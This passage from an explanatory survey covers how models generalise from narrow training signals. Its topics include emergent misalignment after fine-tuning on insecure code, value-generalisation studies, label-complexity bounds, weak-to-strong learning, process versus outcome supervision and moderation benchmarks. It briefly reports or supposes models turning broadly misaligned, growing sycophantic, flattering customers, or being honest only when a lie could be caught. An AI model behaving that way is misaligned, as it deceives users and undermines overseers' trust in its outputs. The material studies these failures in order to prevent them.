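The experiments so far concern what a model learns about its own task, but general-purpose language models can also change in ways that have little to do with the task. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on insecure code and found that they became severely misaligned in general, which researchers call emergent misalignment (recounted in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026). The training examples were compatible with a narrow lesson about code, but the models learned something much broader.

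This broad lesson doesn't seem to be an accident of one training run. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule to look for a model that learned the narrow task equally well but stayed better aligned elsewhere. They found no strong example, but they could predict how aligned a model's answers would be after the narrow fine-tuning from its internal activations on the test questions beforehand. The model's state before fine-tuning therefore seems to have helped determine what it learned from the new examples. This differs from the ResNet experiment, in which the seed alone made a large difference, and it offers some hope of predicting the effects of fine-tuning.

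A filter that outputs only "remove" or "keep" has few ways to show broad misalignment. The risk is greater for a narrow model that writes text, such as one fine-tuned to produce demeaning comments as training data for a student model.

Liu and colleagues tried to predict such side effects for values in general. They took 66 values from the constitution that Anthropic wrote for Claude and asked how training a model on one value changes its adherence to the others. For 49 of the values, they found enough existing data to train models on 4,000 pairs of responses in which one response clearly fitted the value better. They also trained models on synthetic examples of each value. They used four base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters.

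To test the results, they generated 11,188 scenarios in which a model has to choose between two actions, each supported by a different value. A model's score for a value is the average degree to which its choices follow that value in the scenarios that involve it. If *a* is the score for value 2 before training on value 1, and *a′* is the score afterwards, the effect is

G(value 1, value 2) = (a′ − a) / (1 − a) if the score rises, and (a′ − a) / a if it falls

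If a model favours privacy in 60% of the relevant scenarios and training on honesty raises that to 70%, the training has closed a quarter of the remaining gap, so G is 0.10/0.40 = 0.25. If the share instead falls to 45%, G is −0.15/0.60 = −0.25. Calculating G for every combination gives the generalisation matrix, a table with a row for each of the 49 values used in training and a column for each of the 66 values tested.

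The researchers then asked what could predict the matrix before any of this training. They first converted each value's written description into a list of numbers that captures its meaning, and measured how similar the descriptions were. The similarity of two descriptions hardly predicted how training on one value affected the other, with a rank correlation of 0.05 (0 means no relation and 1 means the same order).

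The model's internal activations predicted the matrix better. In one method, the researchers took the difference between the average activations for responses that support a value and for responses that oppose it, which gives a direction for that value inside the model. Comparing these directions predicted the matrix with a correlation of up to 0.45. That is much higher than 0.05, but it accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the ranks.

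Liu and colleagues found the same contrast when they trained 64 models, each on a set of six values, and then inserted text that went against those values into the conversation. The more similar a model's activations for its six values were, the more reliably it stuck to them (a correlation of 0.43). Similarity between the written descriptions made no significant difference.

On the forum, "be kind to beginners" and "be kind to women riders" might therefore read as similar rules without being closely related inside the model. The moderators could train a model on examples of the first rule and find that this had little effect on the second, or that it changed how readily the model criticised a dangerous repair. Liu and colleagues cite a real case in which training for warmth and empathy made models more sycophantic and much more prone to error.

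Training on a value did consistently move models towards that value, so the 0.05 doesn't show that written values are useless. The low figure concerns the spread to other values, and it comes from a fairly crude measure of similarity in wording. Categories that a language model made by sorting the values matched the generalisation matrix better than categories based on similarity of wording, though less well than those based on activations. A careful reader may therefore be able to predict more than a simple comparison of descriptions can.

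### Whether good values generalise less readily than abilities

Alignment researchers have argued for years on online forums about whether abilities generalise further than good values. They mostly have very capable general-purpose systems in mind, but part of the argument applies to narrow models too.

The pessimists' main point is that errors in ability tend to get corrected through feedback from use, while errors in values can persist unless a person notices them. Suppose a robot that builds wheels has learned a wrong habit about spoke tension. Its wheels wobble, and a sufficiently capable robot can trace the wobble to that habit and correct it without its trainers' help. Now suppose the robot has also learned to flatter customers, because its trainers unintentionally rewarded flattery. Nothing about the wheels will reveal this, and if the robot examines its own behaviour, it will judge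 the flattery by values that already favour it.

They add that almost any demanding task improves general ability, even if its designers make mistakes, whereas mistakes in a signal about values teach the wrong values. Some also think the principles of good reasoning are simpler than human values, so training that favours simple solutions will find those principles sooner. Evolution is their favourite example. Human intelligence works well far outside the conditions in which it evolved, but people use contraception, so their desires no longer serve the reproductive success that shaped them.

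Optimists reply that training on preferences also counteracts errors, and that developers can produce such data in large and varied amounts. They also argue that a pretrained model already has concepts such as demeaning somebody, so fine-tuning only has to select the right one, which should take much less information than building an ability. The 80 written answers that shifted the attitudes GPT-3 expressed on sensitive subjects are consistent with this argument. If the intended concept is also the most natural one for the model, a few labels or a short policy should be enough to select it, even if many strange alternatives also fit them in principle.

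The feedback argument applies to a comment filter in a weaker form, because the filter has no goals to protect and the moderators can replace it whenever they like. But it still doesn't correct itself. Members may complain about wrongful removals, while a newcomer who leaves after a sneer the filter missed might never say why.

The optimists' point about pretrained models has mixed support. In the experiments by D'Amour and colleagues, a larger classifier pretrained on a much bigger collection of images scored 55.5% on the pixelated photos, compared with 19.7% for ResNet-50. Its copies varied less than ResNet-50's on those photos but more on photos with altered contrast. Despite CLIP's broad training, a simple classifier built on it still relied on the backgrounds in Waterbirds.

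Multimodal language models, which can discuss images, have had similar trouble. *SpurLens* (2025) asked several of them whether a picture contained a waterbird, and misleading features affected every model's accuracy, although the artificial look of the images may have contributed. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025), the best model scored only 37.9% on a benchmark of cases with misleading features. Both papers tested models from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may well do better.

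A pretrained model contains many concepts close to the intended one. If people reward a model for honesty, it might learn to be honest, or to be honest only when somebody could catch it lying. Both ideas appear throughout human writing. Likewise, a model that interprets the word "demeaning" also knows what is rude, what offends most people and what moderators usually remove. Pretraining probably makes a model unlikely to learn bizarre rules, but it helps less in determining which of several sensible rules the model learns.

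Which neighbouring concept a model learns may depend on the text it was trained on. Several groups that Liu and colleagues cite now train models on documents that describe the desired principles and the reasons for them, before or alongside the usual examples. These groups hope the models will then generalize from the examples as intended.

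## How much a coarse signal can teach in theory

A written policy and a set of labels both eliminate wrong rules, so learning theorists can measure them in the same unit. Suppose every possible rule for the forum is defined by its answers to 100 yes-or-no questions, such as whether it covers self-mockery, quoted insults or teasing between friends. There are then 2<sup>100</sup> candidate rules. The moderators can label comments until they have eliminated the wrong ones, or they can answer some of the questions in writing and label fewer comments.

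### What a policy is worth in labels

The simplest theorem assumes that one of the candidates is exactly right, that the labels contain no mistakes, and that the labelled comments are a random sample of those the filter will meet. Training may then return any candidate that fits all the labels. As *Occam's Razor and PAC Learning* (2014) shows, it is enough to have

n ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

labels. H is the set of candidate rules, |H| is their number, and ln is the natural logarithm. The share of new comments that the filter may get wrong is ε, and δ is the accepted risk that an unlucky sample leads to a worse filter than that. Harvey Mudd College's *Learning Theory*, a set of lecture slides, credits the theorem to Haussler (1988).

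The proof starts with a candidate that gets more than a share ε of comments wrong. Its chance of fitting one random label is below 1 − ε, and its chance of fitting all n is below (1 − ε)<sup>n</sup>, which is less than e<sup>−εn</sup>. At most |H| candidates are this bad, so the chance that at least one of them fits all n labels is below |H| × e<sup>−εn</sup>. Setting this bound equal to δ and solving for n gives the formula.

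With ε and δ both set to 0.05 and 2<sup>100</sup> candidates, the formula gives (69.3 + 3.0) / 0.05, or about 1,450 labels. If the moderators' policy settles 80 of the 100 questions, 2<sup>20</sup> candidates remain (about a million), and the number of labels falls to (13.9 + 3.0) / 0.05, or about 340. Each settled question halves the number of candidates and saves about 14 labels.

Fourteen labels take only a few minutes, but a 5% limit on the error rate is too lax for this forum. Only 3% of its comments break the rule, so a filter could miss all of them and stay within the limit. With a limit of 0.3%, each answered question saves about 230 labels.

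| Candidate rules | Labels for at most 5% error | Labels for at most 0.3% error |
|---|---|---|
| 2<sup>100</sup> (no policy) | 1,450 | 24,100 |
| 2<sup>20</sup> (policy answers 80 questions) | 340 | 5,600 |

These figures show how a policy and labels trade off, but they don't predict how many labels a real filter needs. The smallest student that Bang and colleagues trained to detect sexism had 12 million parameters. If each parameter takes 16 bits, the model has 2<sup>192,000,000</sup> possible settings, and the formula gives about 2.7 billion labels. The students learned from about ten thousand samples, so training doesn't treat all the settings as equally good candidates.

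### When the policy excludes the right rule

The saving depends on the right rule being among those the policy allows. According to lecture notes from the University of Delaware, a narrower set of candidate rules protects better against overfitting, in which a model learns accidents of its training examples, but can also build in a stronger bias.

Suppose the policy bans any remark that ties ability to sex, including useful warnings about long-reach brake levers. If such warnings make up 2% of comments, and every rule that the policy allows would remove them, the filter will get at least 2% of comments wrong. Labeling 3 million comments instead of 300 would not lower that minimum, as long as training chooses only among those rules. The course notes *Statistical Learning Theory* give a guarantee for this case, which is that the filter will probably do at most ε worse than the best rule available.

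Even that weaker guarantee takes more labels. A standard bound is 2 ln(2|H|/δ) / ε², or about 14,000 labels for 2<sup>20</sup> candidates and ε = δ = 0.05, compared with 340 when one candidate is exactly right. A policy that answers 80 questions and gets one wrong could therefore be worse than no policy.

Labels can at least expose the mistake, because eventually no permitted rule will fit all of them. But this only helps if the moderators trust their labels. Crowdworkers disagree so often about hate speech that a forum relying on them might blame the contradictions on careless labelling and leave the policy unchanged.

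### Many weak labels and a few strong ones

The two bounds also show how fast a filter improves with more labels. If one candidate is exactly right, the error falls roughly in proportion to 1/n, which learning theorists call the fast rate, and halving the error takes twice as many labels. If no candidate is exactly right, the error beyond that of the best candidate falls at the slow rate, in proportion to 1/√n, and halving this excess takes four times as many labels.

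Robinson, Jegelka and Sra (2020), in *Strength from Weakness*, asked whether cheap labels of another kind can move learning from the slow rate to the fast one. They call these weak labels, and the verdicts people want strong labels. A weak label may be coarse. For example, the hashtag #dog on a photo leaves out the children who are also in it. A weak label may also be unreliable, such as a scan classification by a medical student instead of an experienced doctor. By this definition, a language model's verdict on a comment under the forum's policy is a weak label for what the moderators would have decided.

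In the first stage of their method, a model learns to predict a large number m of weak labels, and in doing so learns features, which are numbers that summarise each item. In the second stage, another model takes these features and the item itself as input, and learns from a small number n of strong labels.

The final model inherits the errors of the first stage. If those errors shrink in proportion to 1/√m, as is common, they become as small as 1/n only when m reaches about n². Ignoring constant factors, a forum with 100 moderator verdicts would need about 10,000 weak labels to learn at the fast rate, and one with 1,000 verdicts would need a million. These figures apply to categorical weak labels. For continuous ones, the proof requires m to grow with n⁴, so a forum with 100 verdicts would need 100 million weak labels.

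None of this works unless the weak task has something to do with the strong one. Robinson and colleagues express the connection in two conditions. The central condition compares the best predictor f* with every other predictor f:

average of e<sup>−η × (loss of f − loss of f*)</sup> ≤ 1

where η is a positive constant. The exponential is large whenever f does much better than f* on an item, so the average can stay below 1 only if that hardly ever happens. This is likely when the item and its features almost settle the strong label. Threats probably come close to meeting the condition. Jokes between friends may not, if the moderators themselves would give different verdicts on the same joke.

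The other condition is that a change in the features that hardly affects the weak predictions must also hardly affect the strong ones. Suppose the weak label records only whether a comment mentions women. A model could predict this label perfectly from features that don't distinguish mocking Ana from congratulating her. Those features would be of little use for finding sneers, so even a million such labels might barely help the moderators.

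Robinson and colleagues tested whether the predicted speed-up occurs by training image classifiers on increasing numbers of strong labels, n, while increasing the number of weak labels in proportion to n². They then measured how quickly the error fell, expressed as the exponent γ in 1/n<sup>γ</sup>. The slow rate corresponds to γ = 0.5 and the fast rate to γ = 1.

| Weak labels | γ without them | γ with them |
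|---|---|---|
| Verdicts of a simulated annotator who is right 90% of the time | 0.46 | 0.97 |
| Correct labels with about 10% replaced at random | 0.45 | 0.81 |
| Twenty broad categories, such as "trees", in place of 100 narrow ones, such as "maple" | 0.45 | 0.70 |

Halving the error takes 4.7 times as many strong labels at an exponent of 0.45, 2.7 times as many at 0.70, and about twice as many at 0.97. The broad categories helped least, perhaps because a model can recognise trees without learning to tell a maple from an oak. Comparing different datasets is risky, though, and all of these tasks had an undisputed correct answer.

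### Students that outdo their teachers

In practice, a student that learns only from a teacher's verdicts often does better than the teacher. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) explains when this should happen. It distinguishes between the student's ability to correct some of the teacher's mistakes and its ability to judge cases on which the teacher gave no verdict.

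Their explanation starts with neighbours, which are nearly identical items, such as a sentence and its paraphrases. Suppose the forum's teacher is a crude rule that flags any comment containing "for a girl". It will wrongly flag "Looking for a girl's bike with 20-inch wheels". Most similar comments, such as "Does anyone have a kids' bike for my daughter?", don't contain the phrase. Suppose a second crude rule correctly marks those as harmless. A student that represents comments by their meaning will tend to treat all these requests alike. To copy the teacher's mistake, it would also have to get the neighbours wrong, which training penalises. So the student correctly treats the comment about the girl's bike as harmless, even though the teacher flagged it.

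How much a coarse signal can teach depends heavily on the student. A student that only counts words can put all its weight on the phrase "for a girl" and reproduce the rule exactly, including its mistakes, without learning anything about comments the rule doesn't cover. Data programming's guarantee also leaves no room for a student to improve on its teacher, because it assumes that once the rules' labels are known, nothing else in a comment helps predict the correct label.

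Lang and colleagues turned the argument into a bound. For a student that gives neighbours the same verdict,

student's true error ≤ (share of cases where it disagrees with the teacher) + α × (1 − 1.5c)

where α is the teacher's error rate. The number c measures how well the teacher's right and wrong verdicts mix. If a group contains a given share of the correctly labelled items, its neighbours must include at least c times that share of the wrongly labelled ones. With c = 0, the bound allows the student's deviations from the teacher to add to the teacher's errors. As c rises, the limit falls, and it can drop below α. A further term grows with the share of items whose neighbours the student treats differently.

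The researchers tested the theory on film reviews. The teacher labelled a review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", negative if the reverse was true, and otherwise left it unlabelled. The student was a simple classifier that used features from SentenceBERT, a pretrained model that represents the meaning of sentences. The researchers found neighbours by having language models paraphrase the reviews. The errors are the worst of five training runs, and the limit comes from a slightly tighter version of the bound.

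| | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's error, where it gave a verdict | 11% | 33% |
| Mixing of right and wrong verdicts (c) | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Limit on the student's error | 5% | 37% |
| Student's actual error on these reviews | 4% | 35% |
| Student's error where the teacher gave no verdict | 16% | 29% |

The student corrected most of the teacher's mistakes on negative reviews but made no net improvement on positive ones. The theory predicted this difference, which is good evidence for it, although the test used only one dataset and one very crude teacher. On reviews the teacher skipped, the student did much better than guessing in both classes.

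The same argument explains why the student learns some of the interpreter's mistakes. If the forum's interpreter labels every remark like "Not bad, for a girl" as a compliment, the remarks most similar to each mislabelled one are mislabelled too. No correct label nearby contradicts the pattern, so the student learns it. Random errors are much less harmful, even if there are more of them.

In the image experiments by Robinson and colleagues, the simulated annotator's errors also depended on the picture, and its labels still helped at least as much as randomly corrupted ones. The student model also learned from strong labels, which may have kept it from copying the pattern in the annotator's errors. Strong labels are also needed to check the theory's conditions, because measuring how right and wrong verdicts mix requires knowing which ones are wrong.

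### One verdict for a whole sequence of steps

Some narrow models act in steps. A wheel-building robot, for example, laces the spokes, tightens them and trues the rim. A person could score each step (process supervision) or only the finished wheel (outcome supervision). Outcome supervision is coarser and usually cheaper, but a low score for a wobbly wheel doesn't show which step went wrong.

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, proved that having only a total score for each sequence matters less than most researchers had assumed. Their method uses recorded sequences and their totals to fit a function that scores individual steps, so that the step scores add up to the totals. The function could still score steps wrongly. It might score the lacing too high and the tightening too low by the same amount, and the errors would cancel. If the robot then learned to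 lace differently, the errors might no longer cancel, and the function would give the new behaviour the wrong total.

The result limits how far the estimated value of a new behaviour can be from its true value. Up to a constant factor, the error is at most

K<sup>3/2</sup> × √(C × ln(|R|/δ) / n)

where K is the number of steps, n the number of recorded sequences, and R the set of candidate scoring functions. C describes coverage. It is the largest ratio between how often the new behaviour takes some action in some situation and how often the recorded behaviour did. If the records never show the robot tightening a spoke on a half-laced wheel, and the new behaviour includes this, C is infinite and the bound promises nothing.

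Earlier analyses often required the records to cover whole sequences of choices, which is far more demanding than covering each situation and action. If each of ten choices is twice as likely under a new behaviour, one particular sequence of them can be 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, times as likely. Jia and colleagues need only the ratio for each situation and action, which might be 2.

The proof uses the fact that different sequences pass through the same situation. A robot can arrive at a half-laced wheel in several ways and finish it in several ways. If the scoring function were badly wrong about some of the ways of reaching the half-laced wheel, those errors would combine with many different endings and couldn't cancel in all of them. So if the totals are accurate, the partial sums must be fairly accurate too.

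Since ln(|R|/δ) equals ln|R| + ln(1/δ), narrowing the candidates reduces the data needed here, just as it does for labels. A written statement of what makes a good wheel could therefore partly make up for having no scores on the steps. But doubling the number of steps, K, multiplies the number of sequences the bound requires by eight. Theorists consider that growth mild, but it might be a problem for a workshop.

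A follow-up, *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025), studied robots that gather their own experience as they learn. With good coverage, scoring outcomes was again almost as good as scoring steps. But the paper also constructed two-step problems where the number of attempts needed grows with the square of d, the number of dimensions in the scoring rule, if steps are scored, and exponentially in d if only outcomes are. General coverage is poor in these problems. A learner with step scores can still succeed by exploiting the simple form of the scoring rule, but a learner with outcome scores sees only the sum of the two step scores, which hides that form.

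It also matters whether the person gives a score or just a yes or no. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (2025) divides a sequence of K steps into m segments and gives each segment its own feedback. When the feedback is the segment's total score, more segments hardly help. When it is a yes-or-no verdict, the bounds on the learner's losses contain the factor e<sup>Kr/2m</sup>, where r is the highest possible score for one step. For ten steps with scores of up to 1, this factor is about 148 with one verdict on the whole sequence, 12 with two segments and 1.6 with a verdict on every step. A likely reason is that good and excellent sequences both nearly always get a yes, so the learner can seldom tell them apart.

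### Step verdicts in practice

Experiments with language models that solve mathematics problems have mostly favoured verdicts on each step over verdicts on the final answer. Mathematics involves no values, but it allows an unusually clean comparison. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) found that the two kinds of feedback led to similar numbers of wrong answers on primary-school problems. In one comparison, a model trained only on whether its answers were right got 23.5% wrong, and one trained to imitate people's written solutions got 22.3% wrong.

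The models differed more in the reasoning behind their right answers. The best model that learned directly from whether the answer was right made a mistake in the working of 12.4% of the problems it answered correctly, compared with 3.8% for a model trained with human judgments of the steps. Both figures are rough because raters disagreed a good deal about what counted as a mistake.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) used harder problems and far more feedback. People gave about 800,000 verdicts on individual steps, and the team trained a model to predict them. From many attempts at each problem, this model picked the solution it rated best. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, its choices were right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a model trained on outcomes and 61.3% for taking the most common answer.

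The two models had learned from different solutions, so the team also ran a smaller comparison in which only the kind of verdict varied. The large step-trained model gave the verdicts in place of human judges. Models trained on step verdicts did better at every amount of data tested.

Jia and colleagues suggest that such gaps come from imperfect training methods, not from a lack of information in the outcomes. A result from Uesato and colleagues supports this view. A model trained to predict whether a solution would reach the right answer agreed more closely with human verdicts on the steps than with its own training labels. So the outcomes did carry information about the steps, at least for simple problems.

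But the theorem applies only weakly to these experiments. When a language model writes, each new situation includes all the text so far, so two different solutions never reach the same situation. Jia and colleagues point out that covering the situations then becomes nearly as demanding as covering whole sequences. Their result is therefore more useful for robots than for language models.

The outcomes also measured something different from the theorem's total score, which adds up the true quality of every step. A check on the final answer gives full marks to a solution that is right by luck. When Lightman and colleagues marked a solution as correct only if the large model approved every step, outcome supervision improved noticeably, though step verdicts still did better. A single verdict can therefore be coarse without being misleading, but only if the person giving it has checked everything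 that matters. A forum filter that removes a sneer because it mentions women gets the right outcome for the wrong reason, and a moderator who checks only the outcome will reward it.

### Which errors the student inherits

A forum that has several possible teachers (two language models and a set of keyword rules, say) would naturally trust the most accurate one most. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, showed that this can be a bad choice. They study students that learn linearly, such as a simple classifier on top of a frozen pretrained model. A student of this kind can represent some patterns and not others. It inherits the part of a teacher's error that it can represent and filters out the rest:

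student's error = (error it would have even with perfect labels) + (inherited part of the teacher's error)

This exact form holds for the simplest students in the paper. Errors are average squared differences from the truth. In one example, the teachers have an average error of 5 in two worlds, but the student has an error of 3 in one and 6 in the other. The worlds differ only in whether the student can represent the larger part of the teachers' error. An inaccurate teacher may therefore be better than an accurate one if the student can learn only the accurate teacher's mistakes. Li and Cai proved that weighting teachers by their own errors can be worse than the best weighting by an arbitrarily large factor, counting only the error that the student could have avoided.

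Li and Cai constructed a case in which the forum cannot find the better teacher by studying how the teachers and the student behave on unlabelled comments. Let u, z and v be three features of a comment, each +1 or −1 with equal chance and independent of the others. One teacher gives every comment the score 2u + z + v. The student can represent u and z but not v, so it learns 2u + z. The true score could be either ½u + v or its negative, −½u − v.

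| | Truth is ½u + v | Truth is −½u − v |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's error | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Student's error | 4.25 | 8.25 |

The comments, the teacher's scores and the student's scores are identical in both worlds, but the forum should train the student only in the second. In the first it should use the teacher directly, because training a student makes things worse. The paper's example also has a second teacher, and the best way to weight the two teachers differs between the worlds. Collecting more unlabelled comments or training more students on them wouldn't help.

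A few correct labels can be enough to choose how much weight to give each teacher. With m teachers, the choice depends on at most m − 1 unknown quantities, however many features the student uses. The expected loss from choosing badly is proportional to that number divided by the number of correct labels. With three teachers, the moderators have at most two quantities to estimate, so they may need far fewer labels than they would to train the filter from scratch.

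The theory covers squared error and linear students, and all the experiments use artificial data. In one experiment, the rank correlation between a teacher's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when the teacher's errors had no structure and 0.34 when they did. Li and Cai leave open how often real teachers make structured errors. An interpreter that consistently misreads polite sneers would be an example, and a small random sample of labelled comments might contain no polite sneers.

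## Written policy against worked examples on the same moderation task

A forum that has run for a few years could show an interpreter its written policy or its archive of past decisions. In September 2026, Majumdar and colleagues compared these two kinds of guidance on the same posts from Bluesky. Their benchmark, ModerationBench, has 4,000 posts in four sets of 1,000, and many include images.

| Set | How the researchers chose the posts | Share they judged unsafe |
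|---|---|---|
| Random | A sample of everything posted from March to December 2025 | 2.7% |
| Moderated | Posts that Bluesky had labelled, spread evenly over nine labels such as "rude", "threat" and "porn" | 83.7% |
| Near-moderated | Unlabelled posts that closely resembled the moderated ones | 34.6% |
| Safe | Posts from verified organisations such as news outlets | 0% |

Two of the researchers judged every post independently, and a third settled disagreements. Agreement between the first two (Cohen's kappa) was 0.81, which is high for this kind of material. The researchers used Bluesky's published label definitions and added a codebook for borderline cases after a trial on 100 posts. By this standard, more than a third of the near-moderated posts broke the rules, although Bluesky's system had moderated none of them.

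### Rules or precedents in the prompt

The researchers gave the models Bluesky's 242-word list of label definitions alone, with the reasons for moderation, with detailed rules on what each label covers and exempts, or with both. Bluesky doesn't publish the rules its moderators use, so the researchers wrote the detailed rules with a language model's help, mostly from the documentation of the commercial image classifier behind Bluesky's automatic labels.

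In the other condition, the models saw ten posts for each of Bluesky's labels and ten safe ones. The researchers picked these posts at random, picked the most typical ones for each label, or searched for those most similar to the post under review. The models also received the list of definitions, so the experiment compares two additions to a short policy and doesn't test examples alone.

With the complete policy, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash reached an F1 of 0.60 on the random posts. With typical examples it reached 0.59, while Bluesky's own system reached 0.22. The difference between 0.60 and 0.59 comes down to a single post. The published scores fit a total of 24 unsafe posts in the random set (the paper gives their share as 2.7% in one place and 2.4% in another), and working backwards from the scores gives these counts:

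| Model | Guidance | Unsafe posts caught, of 24 | Safe posts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Complete policy | 16 | 13 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Typical examples | 16 | 14 |
| Gemma 4 | Complete policy | 16 | 22 |
| Gemma 4 | Typical examples | 22 | 48 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Complete policy | 14 | 31 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Typical examples | 21 | 56 |
| Bluesky's system | Its own rules | 3 | 0 |

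The F1 scores of the other two models were also close (0.52 and 0.47 for Gemma 4, 0.41 and 0.42 for GPT-5.6), but with examples, both models caught more unsafe posts and wrongly flagged about twice as many safe ones. The examples might therefore suit a forum whose moderators check every flagged comment, while the policy would probably be better for one that removes comments automatically.

Twenty-four posts are too few to support firm conclusions. The near-moderated set gives firmer evidence because it contains about 350 unsafe posts, and scores with the two kinds of guidance were close there too. Gemini scored 0.83 with the policy and 0.84 with examples, Gemma 0.81 and 0.82, and GPT-5.6 0.79 and 0.76. Gemma 4 was the only open model that handled examples well. Others, such as the Qwen models, did better with the policy.

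The study's design favoured the policy in two ways. The annotators had applied written definitions, so a model that followed the policy's text closely was following their method. The examples were Bluesky's own decisions, and the annotators disagreed with about one in six such decisions. The two approaches still performed about equally well, which counts somewhat in favour of the examples.

Using the worked examples was much slower and more expensive, however. Gemma 4 took over six times as long per post, partly because the examples contained so many images and partly because the researchers had to split them across three prompts. The bill for all 4,000 posts rose from $41 to $113 for Gemini and from $63 to $2,001 for GPT-5.6.

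### What the details add

Models given only the list of definitions flagged far too many random posts. Adding the detailed rules roughly halved the share they flagged and raised F1 by up to 25%. The detailed rules helped every model, while the reasons for moderation helped only some, notably the Qwen models.

The label "rude" shows why, because its short definition covers crude language without a constructive purpose, while the detailed rules exempt crude language about a situation or an object. Swearing at a seized bottom bracket therefore violates the short definition but not the detailed rules. About 95% of Gemma 4's decisions on the random posts stayed the same at every level of detail, but the other 5% amount to about 50 posts, twice the number of unsafe ones.

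### When precedents do better than rules

Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, found a much larger benefit from past decisions. They tested Jev and Laya, two models that read text as a language model does but return only a choice or a score. In one task, the models had to pick which of Facebook's 41 hate-speech policies a sentence violated, if any.

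| What Jev received | Correct outcomes |
|---|---|
| All the written rules | 29.4% |
| The five most similar past decisions | 50.9% |
| Both | 51.6% |

Jev had an easier task when it received only past decisions, because it could choose only among the policies that appeared in them. When it received the rules, it had to choose among all 41 policies, with or without past decisions. Adding the decisions to the rules raised its score by 22 points, or by 17 when it received the full text instead of a shortened version. On the rules of Reddit communities, the gain was 12 points in six large communities and 5 in a broader test. Laya gained 9 points on Facebook's policies and little or nothing on Reddit's.

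This seems to conflict with the near tie on Bluesky, but the two sets of examples had different sources. The Facebook decisions came from the same collection as the test verdicts, so they could show Jev how those particular annotators applied each policy. The Bluesky examples came from a system that the annotators often disagreed with.

Mazzoni and Failla also ran a version of ModerationBench with descriptions in place of the images. They gave Jev no written policy, only the five most similar posts with the researchers' own verdicts, and its F1 rose from 0.73 to 0.79. In the original experiment, similar examples had worked worst. Averaged over ten models, they led to false alarms on 28.7% of the random posts, compared with 13.6% for typical examples. All the safe examples in that experiment came from verified organisations, so a model judging a coarse joke would have seen many similar violations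 and hardly any similar harmless posts. This may explain the extra false alarms.

For the bicycle forum, this suggests that an archive is most useful if the current moderators made the decisions in it and it includes the comments they left up.

### Classifiers trained on many labels

ModerationBench showed each model about a hundred examples in its prompt. It didn't test a classifier trained on thousands of labels, which is the usual alternative to a written policy.

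In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, two open models with about 20 and 120 billion parameters. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), each model takes a policy and a piece of content, reasons in writing about how the policy applies, and returns a verdict. The approach comes from an internal tool called Safety Reasoner, which OpenAI trained by rewarding it for matching human experts' verdicts, so that tool also depended on case-by-case labels.

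OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports the scores. In the hardest test, a model had to apply several policies to each text and got credit only if every verdict was right. The larger safeguard model got credit for 46.3% of the texts, the ordinary open model it was built from for 32.5%, and GPT-5 for 43.2%. On a public set of moderation examples from 2022, the larger safeguard model reached an F1 of 0.83 and GPT-5 reached 0.80. GPT-5 scored slightly higher on ToxicChat, a set of messages to a chatbot.

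OpenAI says it has seen classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labels outperform gpt-oss-safeguard working from the policy, and that training one may be worth the effort for more complex risks. It gives no figures and doesn't name the tasks, though a company has little reason to invent a weakness in its own product. OpenAI recommends gpt-oss-safeguard when harms change quickly, labels are scarce, or a good explanation matters more than speed.

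*Iris Content Guard*, a 2026 paper by Ovalle, Proud and colleagues from the AI company Reflection, describes a classifier that checks conversations with AI assistants for 14 kinds of harm. They trained it on about 60,000 labelled records and another 107,000 for which a larger model had estimated the probability of each harm. The classifier doesn't read a policy when it runs.

| F1 on Reflection's own benchmark | Users' requests | Assistants' replies |
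|---|---|---|
| Iris Content Guard | 88.8% | 89.0% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, given the policy | 76.5% | 67.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, given the policy | 74.7% | 64.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, given the policy | 88.5% | 80.3% |

The trained classifier beat both safeguard models by more than ten points. But its 60,000 labels came from a jury of language models that applied the written policy. (The jury agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 88% of requests and 83% of replies.) The classifier had therefore learned in training the same policy that the safeguard models read for every decision. This fits what Bang and colleagues and Anthropic found with their own classifiers, but it provides little evidence about labels that people make without a policy.

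The advantage also shrinks against newer models. DeepSeek's 2026 general-purpose model, when given the policy to read, almost matched the classifier on requests, though it used about five times as much computation per item. On public benchmarks, the best large model scored slightly higher than the classifier after Ovalle and colleagues removed items whose labels conflicted with the policy. But they used two of the large models to select those items, which may have favored those two models.

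A trained classifier still has one practical advantage when false alarms must be kept low. Suppose the forum's moderators can review at most 5% of the harmless comments. They can raise the classifier's threshold until it flags no more than that. At that setting, Iris Content Guard caught 78.6% of harmful requests, while DeepSeek's model caught only 46.6%. Models that reason before they answer tend to give probabilities very close to 0 or 1, so raising the threshold discards many real violations along with the false alarms.

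Meta's researchers ran into the same problem in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*. They reduced it by having the model give a first verdict, answer narrower questions about the content, and then give a final verdict. On one task, the share of violations the model caught at 90% precision rose from 5% to 59%.

Fine-tuning also did better than prompting in *Case as Judge*. Fixed examples in the prompt raised a model's precision on safe content from 48% to 66%, while fine-tuning raised it to 80%. However, Meta's results with a few hundred labels suggest that tens of thousands may not always be necessary.

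### Whether the verdicts follow the text

A model can reach the right verdict without using the policy it was given. Majumdar and colleagues therefore asked the models to quote the passages behind their decisions on the moderated posts. Gemma 4 never cited 50.3% of the complete policy's 177 rules, Qwen 3.5 never cited 47.5%, and 40.1% appeared in neither model's answers. The uncited shares were similar for Gemini and GPT-5.6.

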